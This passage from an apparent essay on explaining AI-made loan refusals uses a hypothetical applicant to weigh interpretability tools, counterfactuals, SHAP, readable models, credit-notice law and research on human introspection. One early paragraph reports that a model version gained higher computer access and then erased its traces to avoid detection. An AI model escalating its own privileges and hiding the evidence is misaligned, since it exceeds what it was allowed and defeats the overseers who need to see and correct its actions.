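The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, measures the causal effect of a model's activations on its later outputs, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It justifies the method by arguing that these concepts behave like the contents of a "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain holds the information available for report and deliberate reasoning.

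This should be less open to invention than a description written by a language model. But the average comes from other texts, so finding "maternity" with the lens would not show that it had affected the verdict on Ms A. If the theory is right, most of the model's processing happens outside this workspace, and a reason there could influence the output even though the model could not report it. That would fit the addition example, in which the model did not report its parallel estimates.

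For a court, an oracle's answer or an NLA's description is closer to another self-explanation than to evidence of a cause, because a language model wrote it and it may contain invented details. It can still be a good lead. Bazzani and Mossing recount that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain higher access rights on a computer and then removed the traces. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. If a description of Ms A.'s file mentioned future children, the expert would know to test for that next.

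### Drafting, checking and the remaining errors

The lender could have the model draft the letter, then change each fact the letter names, run the file again many times and delete any reason that makes no difference to the decision. The lender could then test the facts the letter leaves out, perhaps using an NLA to help choose them. If it tests the omitted facts as thoroughly as the named ones, the letter could come close to meeting all six conditions.

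Most of that checking needs no access to the model's internals. Access is needed only for questions that changing the text can't settle, such as whether the model treated the leave as lost pay or as a sign of future children.

Some errors would remain, and none of the laws that apply to Ms A. sets a tolerable rate. The same error rate can also mean very different things for different letters. Suppose maternity leave influenced 50 of 1,000 refusals of applicants who had taken it, and the model's statements had the error rates of the trained Qwen3 8B, 14% in each direction:

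| | Leave mattered | Leave did not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter names the leave | 43 | 133 | 176 |
| Letter does not name it | 7 | 817 | 824 |

The leave would have influenced only 24% of the decisions whose letters cite it, and under 1% of the rest. At the disclosure rates of nine of the eleven frontier models, at least 34 of the 50 affected applicants would receive a letter that did not disclose the influence.

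A court would probably judge the two errors differently. A false attribution could lead an applicant to bring a complaint that fails, but further runs could correct the error before the letter is sent. An omission hides a possible breach of discrimination law from the applicant, the person best placed to challenge it, so she has no reason to ask for further tests.

Regulation B excuses a faulty notice if the fault was a mechanical, electronic or clerical error that occurred despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A lender that sent out the model's self-explanations unchecked, knowing that about one in six was wrong, would struggle to use that defence. A court in Europe would be judging Ms A.'s own letter, so a low average error rate would not help the lender if her letter gave the wrong reason. Courts could more easily accept such an error rate if the lender used the model's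 statements only to decide which refusals to test first.

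## Writing an explanation the affected person can use

Even with an attribution graph of Ms A.'s refusal, the lender would still have to write her a notice. The hypothetical graph for her file attributed half of the score for "refuse" to her debt ratio and employment gap and left the other half unexplained. The three drafts below, also hypothetical, are notices based on that graph.

### One refusal in three drafts

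The expert's draft lists the features and what each added to the score:

| Feature, as labelled by the expert | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Repayments above a stated limit | 0.9 |
| Large share of income already committed | 0.5 |
| Career break | 0.3 |
| Newborn at home | 0.2 |
| No recent payslips | 0.1 |
| Features removed by pruning | 1.0 |
| Error nodes | 1.0 |

The method does not explain the attention patterns, and in this draft the expert has left out the connections between features and anything the same features added to the score for "approve". The list is still faithful to the graph and shows how much is missing, but Ms A. could do very little with it.

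The lender then asks for factors in plain words. The expert groups the features, the lender's compliance staff cut the last two rows and the numbers, and two lines remain:

- debt repayments in relation to income
- gap in employment

Both lines are true, because both factors raised the score for "refuse". But the list looks complete, so a reader cannot tell that half of the score is unexplained. The grouping does more harm by unintentionally making a sign of possible sex discrimination look like an ordinary credit criterion. "Newborn at home" supplied a third of the 0.6 attributed to "gap in employment", and the expert put it there because both concern the same months.

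Finally, the lender writes the notice:

> We have refused your application for a loan of 12,000 euros. The main reason is that your monthly debt repayments are 1,050 euros, which is above our limit of 1,000 euros. A seven-month gap in your employment also counted against you. You are welcome to apply again once your repayments are within the limit.

The lender has now added claims as well as removing them. It took the 1,000 euros from its own guideline. The graph contains a feature for exceeding a limit, but it does not show that the 50 euros made the difference or that debt was the main reason. The last sentence encourages Ms A. to pay off debt, although nobody has checked whether that would help. The notice also leaves out the AI model and the 38 approvals. Each change looks like normal editing, but the resulting notice is no longer faithful to the graph.

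A more candid notice of the same length is possible:

> An AI model refused your application and we adopted its answer. We could trace only half of the model's score for refusal. Most of that half came from your debt repayments, and the rest came from your employment gap, including signs that you had a newborn child. We do not know what produced the other half. When we ran your unchanged file 100 times, the model refused it 62 times and approved it 38 times.

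The six conditions give different results for the two versions:

| Condition | Ordinary notice | Candid notice |
|---|---|---|
| About this case | Yes | Yes |
| True of the process used | Not established, and it omits the model | Yes, as far as the analysis goes |
| Names the main factors and data | Claims to, without evidence for "main" | No, half of the score is unexplained |
| Understandable | Probably | Doubtful |
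| Sufficient to contest | Barely, though she can check the figures | Much better |
| Delivered on time | Only with the developer's help | Only with the developer's help |

Neither version passes. Most lenders would prefer to send the ordinary one, because the candid one practically invites a discrimination claim.

### True reasons that do not help

The advice to reapply could fail even if debt was a reason for the refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for American public housing. The family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone rules it out. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

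Acting on an explanation can reverse a refusal only if the explanation includes at least one changeable fact from every set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself. Here those sets are {assets} and {home}. The model's explanation included nothing from {home}, so acting on it could not reverse the refusal.

Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations by 20 language models, covering decisions under seven sets of rules for computer access and public benefits. Where several reasons for refusal applied, 17,859 explanations gave at least one true reason in full, but in 37% of these the person would still have been refused however they changed the facts cited. The newest commercial models did much better, citing enough to reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of such cases. A language model asked to check whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation, but a strong model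 noticed the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

Those models could read the rules, but nobody has a list of rules for how a frontier model weighs Ms A.'s file. She also cannot undo a past gap in employment, so paying off debt might achieve nothing. So before sending the notice, the lender should check that its reasons are true and that its advice would work.

### Letters that read well

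Language models can already write notices like the third draft. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) describes using GPT-4 to turn SHAP scores for a loan decision into a plain-language account. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a complete refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a case from German Credit, a common research data set. The letter gives the estimated risk (70%, against a limit of 25%) and lists the loan's length as the strongest factor, followed by a low balance in the applicant's current account.

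The letter is clear and more specific than many real ones. But it states that the low balance "raised concerns" about the applicant's ability to keep up repayments. A risk score can show that a low balance counted against someone, but it contains no concerns. The letter also advises asking for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48. That is odd advice for someone with little money in the bank, because each instalment on the same sum would be about 2.7 times as large, before interest.

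Readers like such letters. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) found that professional underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred the loan explanations of a specially trained language model to those of one without that training, including for clarity and trust. These preferences don't show that people understood the explanations.

In *The Glass Box Paradox* (2025), the law professor Nita Farahany describes offering her students three explanations of a credit refusal. They all chose the one that cited a debt-to-income ratio of 47% against a threshold of 43%. She then told them that the lender had probably made it up afterwards, because such systems do not decide in those terms. Her claim may be too strong for language models, since researchers have found recognisable intermediate steps in some of their computations. Even so, Ms A., like the students, would have no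 way to tell a true explanation from an invented one.

### Whether people understand the decision

Experiments with lay people have mostly measured whether an explanation seems fair or informative. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) explained fictional decisions about loans, promotions, insurance and frozen bank accounts in four styles. The first scored the influence of each fact, the second listed changes that would have altered the result, the third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave statistics about people in the same demographic groups.

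In one online experiment, 325 people in the UK each saw one style of explanation, or none, for 12 cases. The style made little difference to how they rated statements such as "I understand the process by which the decision was made". When another 65 people saw all four styles for the same applicant, their ratings differed between styles, and the explanation that cited a similar past customer did worst. Some of the 19 people the researchers interviewed objected to judging someone by what other customers had done.

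Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had 267 people read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had refused. About half also read an explanation of how much each fact had counted and what would have led to approval. This group rated the bank's information as considerably fairer than the others did, and the explanation accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings. It accounted for only 7% of the variation in answers to the narrower question of whether Kim would understand the decision. Of the 134 people who saw an explanation, 51 asked for more about the process or the algorithm, while 23 warned that more information could make it harder to understand.

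Neither experiment tested whether participants had understood correctly, for instance by asking them to predict what would happen to a similar applicant. The explanations were also written for fictional decisions, and Binns and colleagues say they were not concerned with how faithfully an explanation described a real model. A convincing false explanation would therefore have earned the same ratings as a true one.

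American lenders have sent statements of reasons for half a century. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* says the requirement to give reasons was originally meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to give applicants a "valuable educational benefit" by showing them where their credit falls short. The educational benefit depends on applicants understanding the statements, but one search found no studies that tested whether they do.

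None of the experiments in this section showed lay people SAE features or attribution graphs. In the work by Lindsey and colleagues, it was the researchers themselves who gained insight from the graphs. A useful study would give several hundred people the three drafts above and ask each of them what counted against Ms A in the model's decision.

### Whether people spot discrimination

Some explanations can help some readers notice unfair treatment. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model to predict whether American defendants would reoffend, using data with a known racial bias. They showed each of 160 online workers six predictions, all explained in the same style, which was one of the four that Binns and colleagues had used. In two of the six cases, changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction. The workers rated the fairness of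 each prediction from 1 to 7.

Explanations of the individual case revealed the problem better than general descriptions of the model. The most direct style stated that the defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white. It markedly lowered fairness ratings among participants who already thought using race was wrong, but not among the third or so who thought it was fair or had no firm view. This pattern was statistically significant only when the analysis included participants' views on using race, so it needs replication.

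Every case where race changed the prediction was close, with the model's confidence averaging 52%. Ms A.'s case is also close, and the equivalent sentence for her would compare the 62% refusal rate for maternity leave with the 55% rate for unpaid leave. Neither the list of factors nor the ordinary notice gives her such a comparison.

Explanations can also reassure people without good reason. Dodge and colleagues found that people who already trusted such software rated it as fairer when they read a general description of how the model worked. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl studied people who made decisions with advice from an AI system. Explanations that listed the influential facts changed how fair the system seemed, which was related to how often people followed its advice. The explanations did not help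 them recognise when the advice was correct. Explanations may likewise affect how often an employee at Ms A.'s lender accepts the model's refusals without helping the employee recognise which refusals are correct.

### Whether people contest, and whether they win

Ms A. could respond to a refusal by changing her circumstances, for example by paying off a loan, or by disputing the decision, as an applicant refused because of her neighbourhood might. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates the two responses and notes that research has concentrated on the first. The ordinary notice steers Ms A. towards paying off debt, and so implies that the refusal was right.

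To dispute the decision, she may need information other than an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that knowing how uncertain a model was can help someone argue that a decision should be overturned. The 38 approvals do not explain why the model refused her, but they are probably the most useful fact she could take to a complaints office.

Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people which explanations of a refused home loan would best help someone contest it. The most popular choice, with only 29% of the votes, combined the influence of each fact with the changes needed for approval. When asked what they would contest, 28 people mentioned the factors or their weights, and 10 mentioned the use of AI.

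In the main experiment, telling people that Kim could appeal made the process seem fairer. There was no evidence that having a person check uncertain cases had the same effect, or that an explanation made the right to appeal more valuable. Even when told that Kim could appeal, participants on average disagreed that Kim had a voice in the process. But participants in both studies were judging a stranger's loan, and none had to decide whether to contest a refusal of their own.

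The best evidence on whether challenges to algorithmic decisions succeed comes from court and regulatory cases. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 such disputes from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Claimants who had obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs or patterns in its outputs, succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those without such evidence. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Four claimants had received detailed explanations, with weights or thresholds, but had no way to check them, and all four lost.

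These figures overstate the value of evidence, as Stewart largely acknowledges. Lawyers rarely take cases they cannot prove, and strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Stewart coded the cases alone and, in borderline cases, counted claimants as having some evidence if they could make specific, testable claims, which is close to saying they had a good case. Two of the paper's tables give slightly different numbers of claimants without evidence who had finished their cases (11 and 13). Since a settlement counted as a success only if it reached $50,000, disputes as small as Ms A.'s are probably rare in the sample.

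An explanation may matter more earlier, when someone decides whether to see a lawyer. Stewart's data do not include people who gave up after reading a plausible letter.

### Writing for the person who helps her

Few applicants would contest a refusal without help. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that people affected by algorithmic decisions wanted help understanding them and support in challenging them. The most careful reader of Ms A.'s explanation might therefore be a lawyer, an expert witness or an ombudsman (an official who settles complaints outside court).

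A lawyer, an expert witness and an ombudsman would need different material. To decide what to allege, a lawyer would look for "newborn at home" and for any comparison between maternity leave and other leave. An expert witness would want the full list of features, the passages that activate each one, the size of the error nodes, the results of any interventions, and access to the model to repeat those interventions. An ombudsman has an advantage over both because the office receives complaints from many applicants. Evidence that the same feature contributed to 40 refusals after maternity leave would be far more persuasive than a contribution of 0.2 in one graph.

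The lender could thus prepare two documents, a short notice for Ms A. and a technical file for whoever represents her. A lay person would not need to understand the file, so the lender would have less reason to leave out the unexplained half. This is the most promising use of an attribution graph in her case. However, if the analysis and a second expert's check take several days, the bill could approach the value of a 12,000-euro loan, unless an ombudsman or a consumer group spread it over many complaints.

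Stewart proposes a less demanding alternative, a right for applicants to submit up to 50 altered versions of their file and see what the system returns. For Ms A., 50 verdicts would be too few. With 25 runs for each of the two descriptions of her leave, the standard error of the difference in refusal rates would be about 14 percentage points, twice the difference she is looking for. She would need the probability of refusal from each query, not just the verdict.

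A technical file also helps only those who ask for it. Ms A. will not look for a lawyer if her notice mentions only debt and a gap in employment. The lender can leave most of the graph out of the notice, but it must mention the newborn child, because that detail is most likely to make her seek advice.

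## Explaining the decision without opening the model

Ms A.'s lender cannot examine the frontier model's activations, but it can change her file and run the model again. The lender can also change how it makes decisions so that the reasons for later ones are easier to establish and give to applicants.

### What would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that a lender can explain a decision by telling the applicant how his circumstances would have had to differ for the result to change, without describing the model's internal logic. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it with £45,000. They want such counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time. The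 Court of Justice has since suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of this kind.

For Ms A., the obvious fact to change is her debt. The lender lowers the repayments in her file from 1,050 to 1,000 euros, which brings her to the 40% guideline, and changes nothing else. Suppose the model now refuses 30 times in 100 instead of 62. The difference is 32 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The lender could write: "With repayments of 1,000 euros a month, your chance of approval would have been about 70% instead of 38%."

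This sentence is about Ms A.'s own file and the system that refused her. The lender needed 100 extra requests to produce it. She can learn from it that paying off debt would probably help, but it does not guarantee her a loan, because the model would still refuse her three times in ten. If the lender instead followed the majority of 100 runs, approval would be almost certain, and the lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan.

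Paying off the debt may take Ms A. a year, and by then the developer may have retired the model. According to Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should therefore treat the explanation as a promise. If Ms A. paid off the debt, the lender would have to grant the loan, whatever the current model's output. A lender could also make this promise voluntarily.

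### Which change to report

More than one change could have improved Ms A.'s chances, and Barocas and colleagues object that choosing between them is far more subjective than it looks. Wachter and colleagues prefer the smallest change, though they accept that several different ones may be more helpful. To compare euros of debt with euros of income or months of employment, researchers usually divide each change by how much that figure varies among applicants:

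d = Σ |xᵢ − xᵢ′| / MADᵢ

Here xᵢ is the applicant's actual figure and xᵢ′ the altered one. MADᵢ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of applicants' figures from their median. Ms A. could reach the guideline by cutting her repayments by 50 euros or by raising her income by 125 euros, to 2,625. Suppose the MAD is 250 euros for repayments and 500 for income. The distances are then 0.2 and 0.25, so the lender advises her to reduce her debt. At another lender, whose customers' incomes vary twice as much, the distance for income is 0.125, so that lender advises her to earn more, even though her circumstances are the same.

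The advice may also be hard to follow without changing something else. She could earn more by changing employers, but she would then have less time in her job, which the model might count against someone with a recent gap. She could use her savings to pay off a loan, but her savings may be in the file too. The lender could test such combinations if it knew her plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox, because a lender that wants to respect her autonomy must either guess what is good for her or collect more information about her life.

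The lender also cannot assume that a bigger change is always better. A model might refuse 30% of the time at 1,000 euros and 45% of the time at 900, for no defensible reason. The lender should therefore test several amounts before giving advice.

More seriously for Ms A., a search for useful advice favours facts she can change. It would lead the lender to cite her debt even if the employment gap had the larger effect. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations could hide a decision that depended largely on race and leave people believing that the result had been within their control. The American duty to give principal reasons, by contrast, is meant to identify what counted most against the applicant, whether or not she can change it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual explanation and finds that nearly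 all existing tools produce a single family of them.

The lender can avoid much of this by also testing the fixed facts, including the reason for her leave, and reporting every large effect. But it has little incentive to do so. Barocas and colleagues point out that partial disclosure gives the lender a new kind of power. For example, it could choose to describe the change that would qualify her for a loan at a profitable interest rate.

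### Scoring every part of the file

Instead of testing one change at a time, the lender could score every input with SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], summed over every set S of the other inputs.

Here f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their real values and the others have a reference value. The fraction gives equal weight to every order of adding the inputs.

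Suppose the lender scores only the 50 euros of debt above the limit and the employment gap. The refusal rate is 19% with neither, 47% with the excess debt alone, 30% with the gap alone and 62% with both. The excess debt raises the rate by 28 points if it is added first and by 32 if it is added after the gap, so its score is the average, 30. The gap raises the rate by 11 or 15 points, so its score is 13. The two scores add up to 43, the difference in points between 19% and 62%.

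This works well for a form with a few fields. But a loan file with bank statements and an employer's letter might run to 3,000 words. Two inputs have four combinations and 20 have about a million. If each word is an input, the number of combinations for the file has more than 900 digits, so software tests only a sample. If the lender sampled 1,000 combinations and ran each 100 times to estimate a refusal rate, it would need 100,000 requests to explain one decision.

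Removing words also changes the text in ways unrelated to Ms A.'s circumstances. Deleting "1,050" makes her repayments unknown rather than low, and deleting "not" from "has not missed a payment" reverses its meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual substitutes for a missing word, such as random tokens, produce inputs unlike those the model saw in training. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the damage to the text.

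Repeating a fact also lowers the score of each mention. If the file mentions maternity leave three times and any one mention is enough to produce the whole effect, SHAP gives each mention a third of that effect. A reader who looked only at the highest-scoring words could miss that the leave affected the decision.

Even a correct score shows only that an input mattered. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates this with an image of a dog. The map of pixels that count as evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

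The lender could do better by scoring facts instead of words and rewriting every mention of a fact at once. Ten facts, each either kept or replaced with a reference value, give 1,024 combinations. This would amount to a systematic set of counterfactual tests, but the lender would still have to choose the reference values and exclude impossible files, such as one with continuous employment but seven months without payslips.

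### Letting the model read and a rule decide

A lender could instead use the frontier model only to extract a fixed list of facts from each file, and let a published rule or a scorecard (a points table) determine the result. For Ms A., the model would return repayments of 1,050 euros and income of 2,500 euros. Ordinary software would calculate that repayments take up 42% of her income, which exceeds the 40% limit, and refuse her application. "Your repayments are 50 euros above our limit" would then be the actual reason, and with repayments of 1,000 euros she would pass. If the lender used a scorecard, it could again find the principal reasons by the method in the American commentary, because each factor would have its own points.

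Rudin argues for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matches a black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones. If it always matched, nobody would need the black box. An explanation can also match nearly every result while using different facts from the black box. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

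Rudin argues that a simple rule need not be less accurate than a complex model, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending, yet a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts it equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to understand the results and correct the data made a bigger difference.

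Debt, income and savings are structured data of this kind. The objection is stronger for the rest of the file. An employer's letter might say that Ms A. will receive a pay rise in March, and a rule with no field for pay rises will ignore it. Some of the model's 38 approvals may have rested on such details, in which case a strict 40% rule would refuse people who would have repaid. The lender could add a field for confirmed pay rises, but it cannot foresee everything a letter may contain. It could also compare the two systems on past loans, although it will not know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

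The model can still extract facts incorrectly. If it had counted a car loan of 150 euros a month that Ms A. had already paid off, her true ratio would be 36%, and the rule would have refused her by mistake. With ten facts per file, each correct 99% of the time, about one file in ten contains an error. Rudin makes a similar calculation for COMPAS, where a 1% rate of typing errors would put an error in more than half of the forms. But these errors are much easier to find than a hidden reason, because the lender can list the extracted facts in the notice, with the page each came from, and Ms A. can check them against her documents.

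The danger is greater when a field calls for judgement. If the model has to fill in "stable income: yes or no", it may answer "no" because of maternity leave, and the reason for the decision is again hidden inside the model. The same is true of "employment gap" if the model counts maternity leave, but not a sabbatical, as a gap. The lender should therefore ask the model for dates and amounts and put the judgement into the rule, where a court can read it.

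### Language models built to be read

Some researchers are trying to build language models whose computations people can follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

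The models learned only Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. In one model, the circuit for the quotation mark task had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another registers which mark opened it, and attention carries that information to the end.

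Gao and colleagues tested faithfulness much as Arora and colleagues did with neurons. The circuits could do the tasks with the rest of the network held at its average values, and performance collapsed without them. They call this test imperfect, but they also used one circuit to predict a mistake. The model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the text, so they expected a very long list to mislead it, and it did. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

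Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, accept a more limited kind of transparency in return for a much larger model. Their Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Just before the output, it rewrites its activation as the sum of k, a mixture of named concepts, u, a mixture of concepts without names, and a remainder ε. The score for an output token y is then

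score(y) = k · w_y + u · w_y + ε · w_y

where w_y is the list of weights for that token. There are more than 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. Because the score is a simple sum, the contribution of each concept is exact, whereas an SAE only approximates a finished model.

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model's inputs or concepts (agreement), and if training has prepared the model for such changes (validity). Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so it has learned to represent a missing word, which avoids one of the problems with SHAP. Madsen and colleagues also require that an inherently interpretable model's concepts take part in its computation, have accurate labels and account for enough of its output.

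Madsen and colleagues report that concepts contribute 89% of the output scores in the version trained to follow instructions, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. If Ms A.'s score for "refuse" were 4.0, with 1.0 from named concepts, 2.6 from unnamed ones and 0.4 from the remainder, concepts would contribute 90%, yet the lender could name the source of only a quarter of the score. The labels are also imperfect. A language model rated how well each label matched the words its concept promotes, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. A concept labelled "unstable income" could do the same in a loan decision. Adding up the concepts' contributions also does not explain why a concept became active, because an ordinary transformer computes that. The researchers do not claim that the whole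 model is understandable.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size, most from 2023 and 2024. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The instruction-following version averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests and solved only 49% of school-level arithmetic problems, which is discouraging for a model that would have to compare debt ratios. Guide Labs argues that the penalty from its method stays small as models grow, making an interpretable frontier model feasible. Its evidence comes from its own experiments, in which the largest model was Steerling-8B.

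### Which decisions still need the frontier model

The table compares the four approaches. The last column describes Steerling-8B, since the weight-sparse models can only handle Python code.

| Condition | Counterfactual tests | Input scores | Extraction plus a rule | Readable language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About this case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True of the process used | Yes, as a statement about chances | Doubtful for long texts | Yes, if the lender reports the extracted facts | Only for the last step |
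| Names the main factors and data | Only if the lender tests them all | Ranks words, not reasons | Yes | Partly, since many concepts have no name |
| Understandable | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Only after someone rewrites it |
| Sufficient to contest | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Partly |
| Delivered on time | Yes | Yes, at a high cost | Yes | Yes, if the lender runs the model itself |

Only the counterfactual tests and the input scores can help explain the refusal Ms A. has already received, because the other two approaches would have to be in place before the decision. But the lender could offer to decide her application again under a published rule. At 42% she might well be refused again, but she would know the reason.

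A lender therefore does not need a frontier model to decide on an ordinary consumer loan, though it may need one to read the file. The case for using the model's own judgement is stronger when nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. A bank may have to decide whether a new company's business plan is credible, or a benefits office whether medical letters show that someone cannot work. A field called "credible plan" or "unable to work" would already contain the decision, so separating the reading from the deciding would achieve little. The bank or office can instead test how the model's verdict changes when the documents change, or give the decision to a person.

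## Whether human decision-makers are held to the same standard

If a loan officer had refused Ms A., the officer would have given a reason, such as too much debt, and the lender would have put it in the letter without examining the officer's brain. Yet psychologists have found that people often misreport why they chose as they did. Some critics therefore see a double standard in demanding the mechanism behind a model's refusal when the law accepts a person's stated reasons.

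### The case for equal treatment

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, support a right to an explanation but dispute what the explanation should contain. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three levels of explanation for behaviour. The physical level concerns matter and forces, the design level concerns how the parts of a system work together, and the intentional level concerns beliefs, desires and reasons. A loan officer who explains a refusal by saying "She already owes too much" is using the intentional level.

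Zerilli and colleagues argue that people who want a decision about a loan or parole justified need a few relevant reasons rather than a technical history. A judge can say how much weight she gave each factor when sentencing someone, but not how her brain arrived at those weights, and nobody has required her to. Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same kind of explanation from a model, such as a list of the most influential factors or of changes that would have reversed the result. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

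The law firm Debevoise makes a more practical version of the argument. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) distinguishes five things that a company might explain:

- the process, meaning what the people and the AI each did;
- the design, meaning the model's purpose, training and main features;
- the data used to train and run the model;
- the model's inner workings, meaning the mechanism that produced the output;
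- the rationale, meaning the factors that mattered most.

Debevoise argues that American credit law requires the rationale for a decision but not the inner workings behind it. A loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy influenced her, and the law does not require her to say. Debevoise also imagines an AI tool that scores résumés and can identify the two factors that most affected a score, and asks whether a human reviewer could reasonably offer more.

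The answer is probably no, but the example assumes that the tool can name those factors correctly. Debevoise itself says that a language model's account of its own output almost certainly won't be accurate. Ms A.'s lender would therefore have to establish the rationale by testing the model, and could not rely on the comparison with a human reviewer.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument of Zerilli and colleagues to two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. The psychological evidence concerns only how transparent people are. Even if people are no more transparent than models, there may be reasons to tolerate opacity in a loan officer that do not apply to a model.

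### What people know about their own reasons

In a classic study from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that position affected the choice.

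Another experiment is closer to a loan interview. Students watched a teacher with a European accent who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. The students denied that their liking for him had affected their opinion of these traits. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

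Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing their own thought processes. They asked 152 students to read a passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. An outsider could thus have guessed nearly all of what the readers reported, which is also the main worry about a model's explanation of its own output.

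On this theory, people are often right about why they made a decision when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. An officer who refused Ms A. because 42% is above 40% would probably give that reason correctly. If the maternity leave had been the deciding factor, the officer might sincerely cite the debt instead.

These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so a person who mentioned the feel of the stockings was not necessarily mistaken. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that participants' ideas of what the experimenters wanted could explain the data. Other critics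 found that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that later writers, in drawing conclusions from the stocking experiment, confuse introspection on a decision process with knowledge of what caused that process. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings without knowing that their position affected the comparison. Introspection may therefore be reliable about the process, but that does not help Ms A., who wants to know what caused the refusal.

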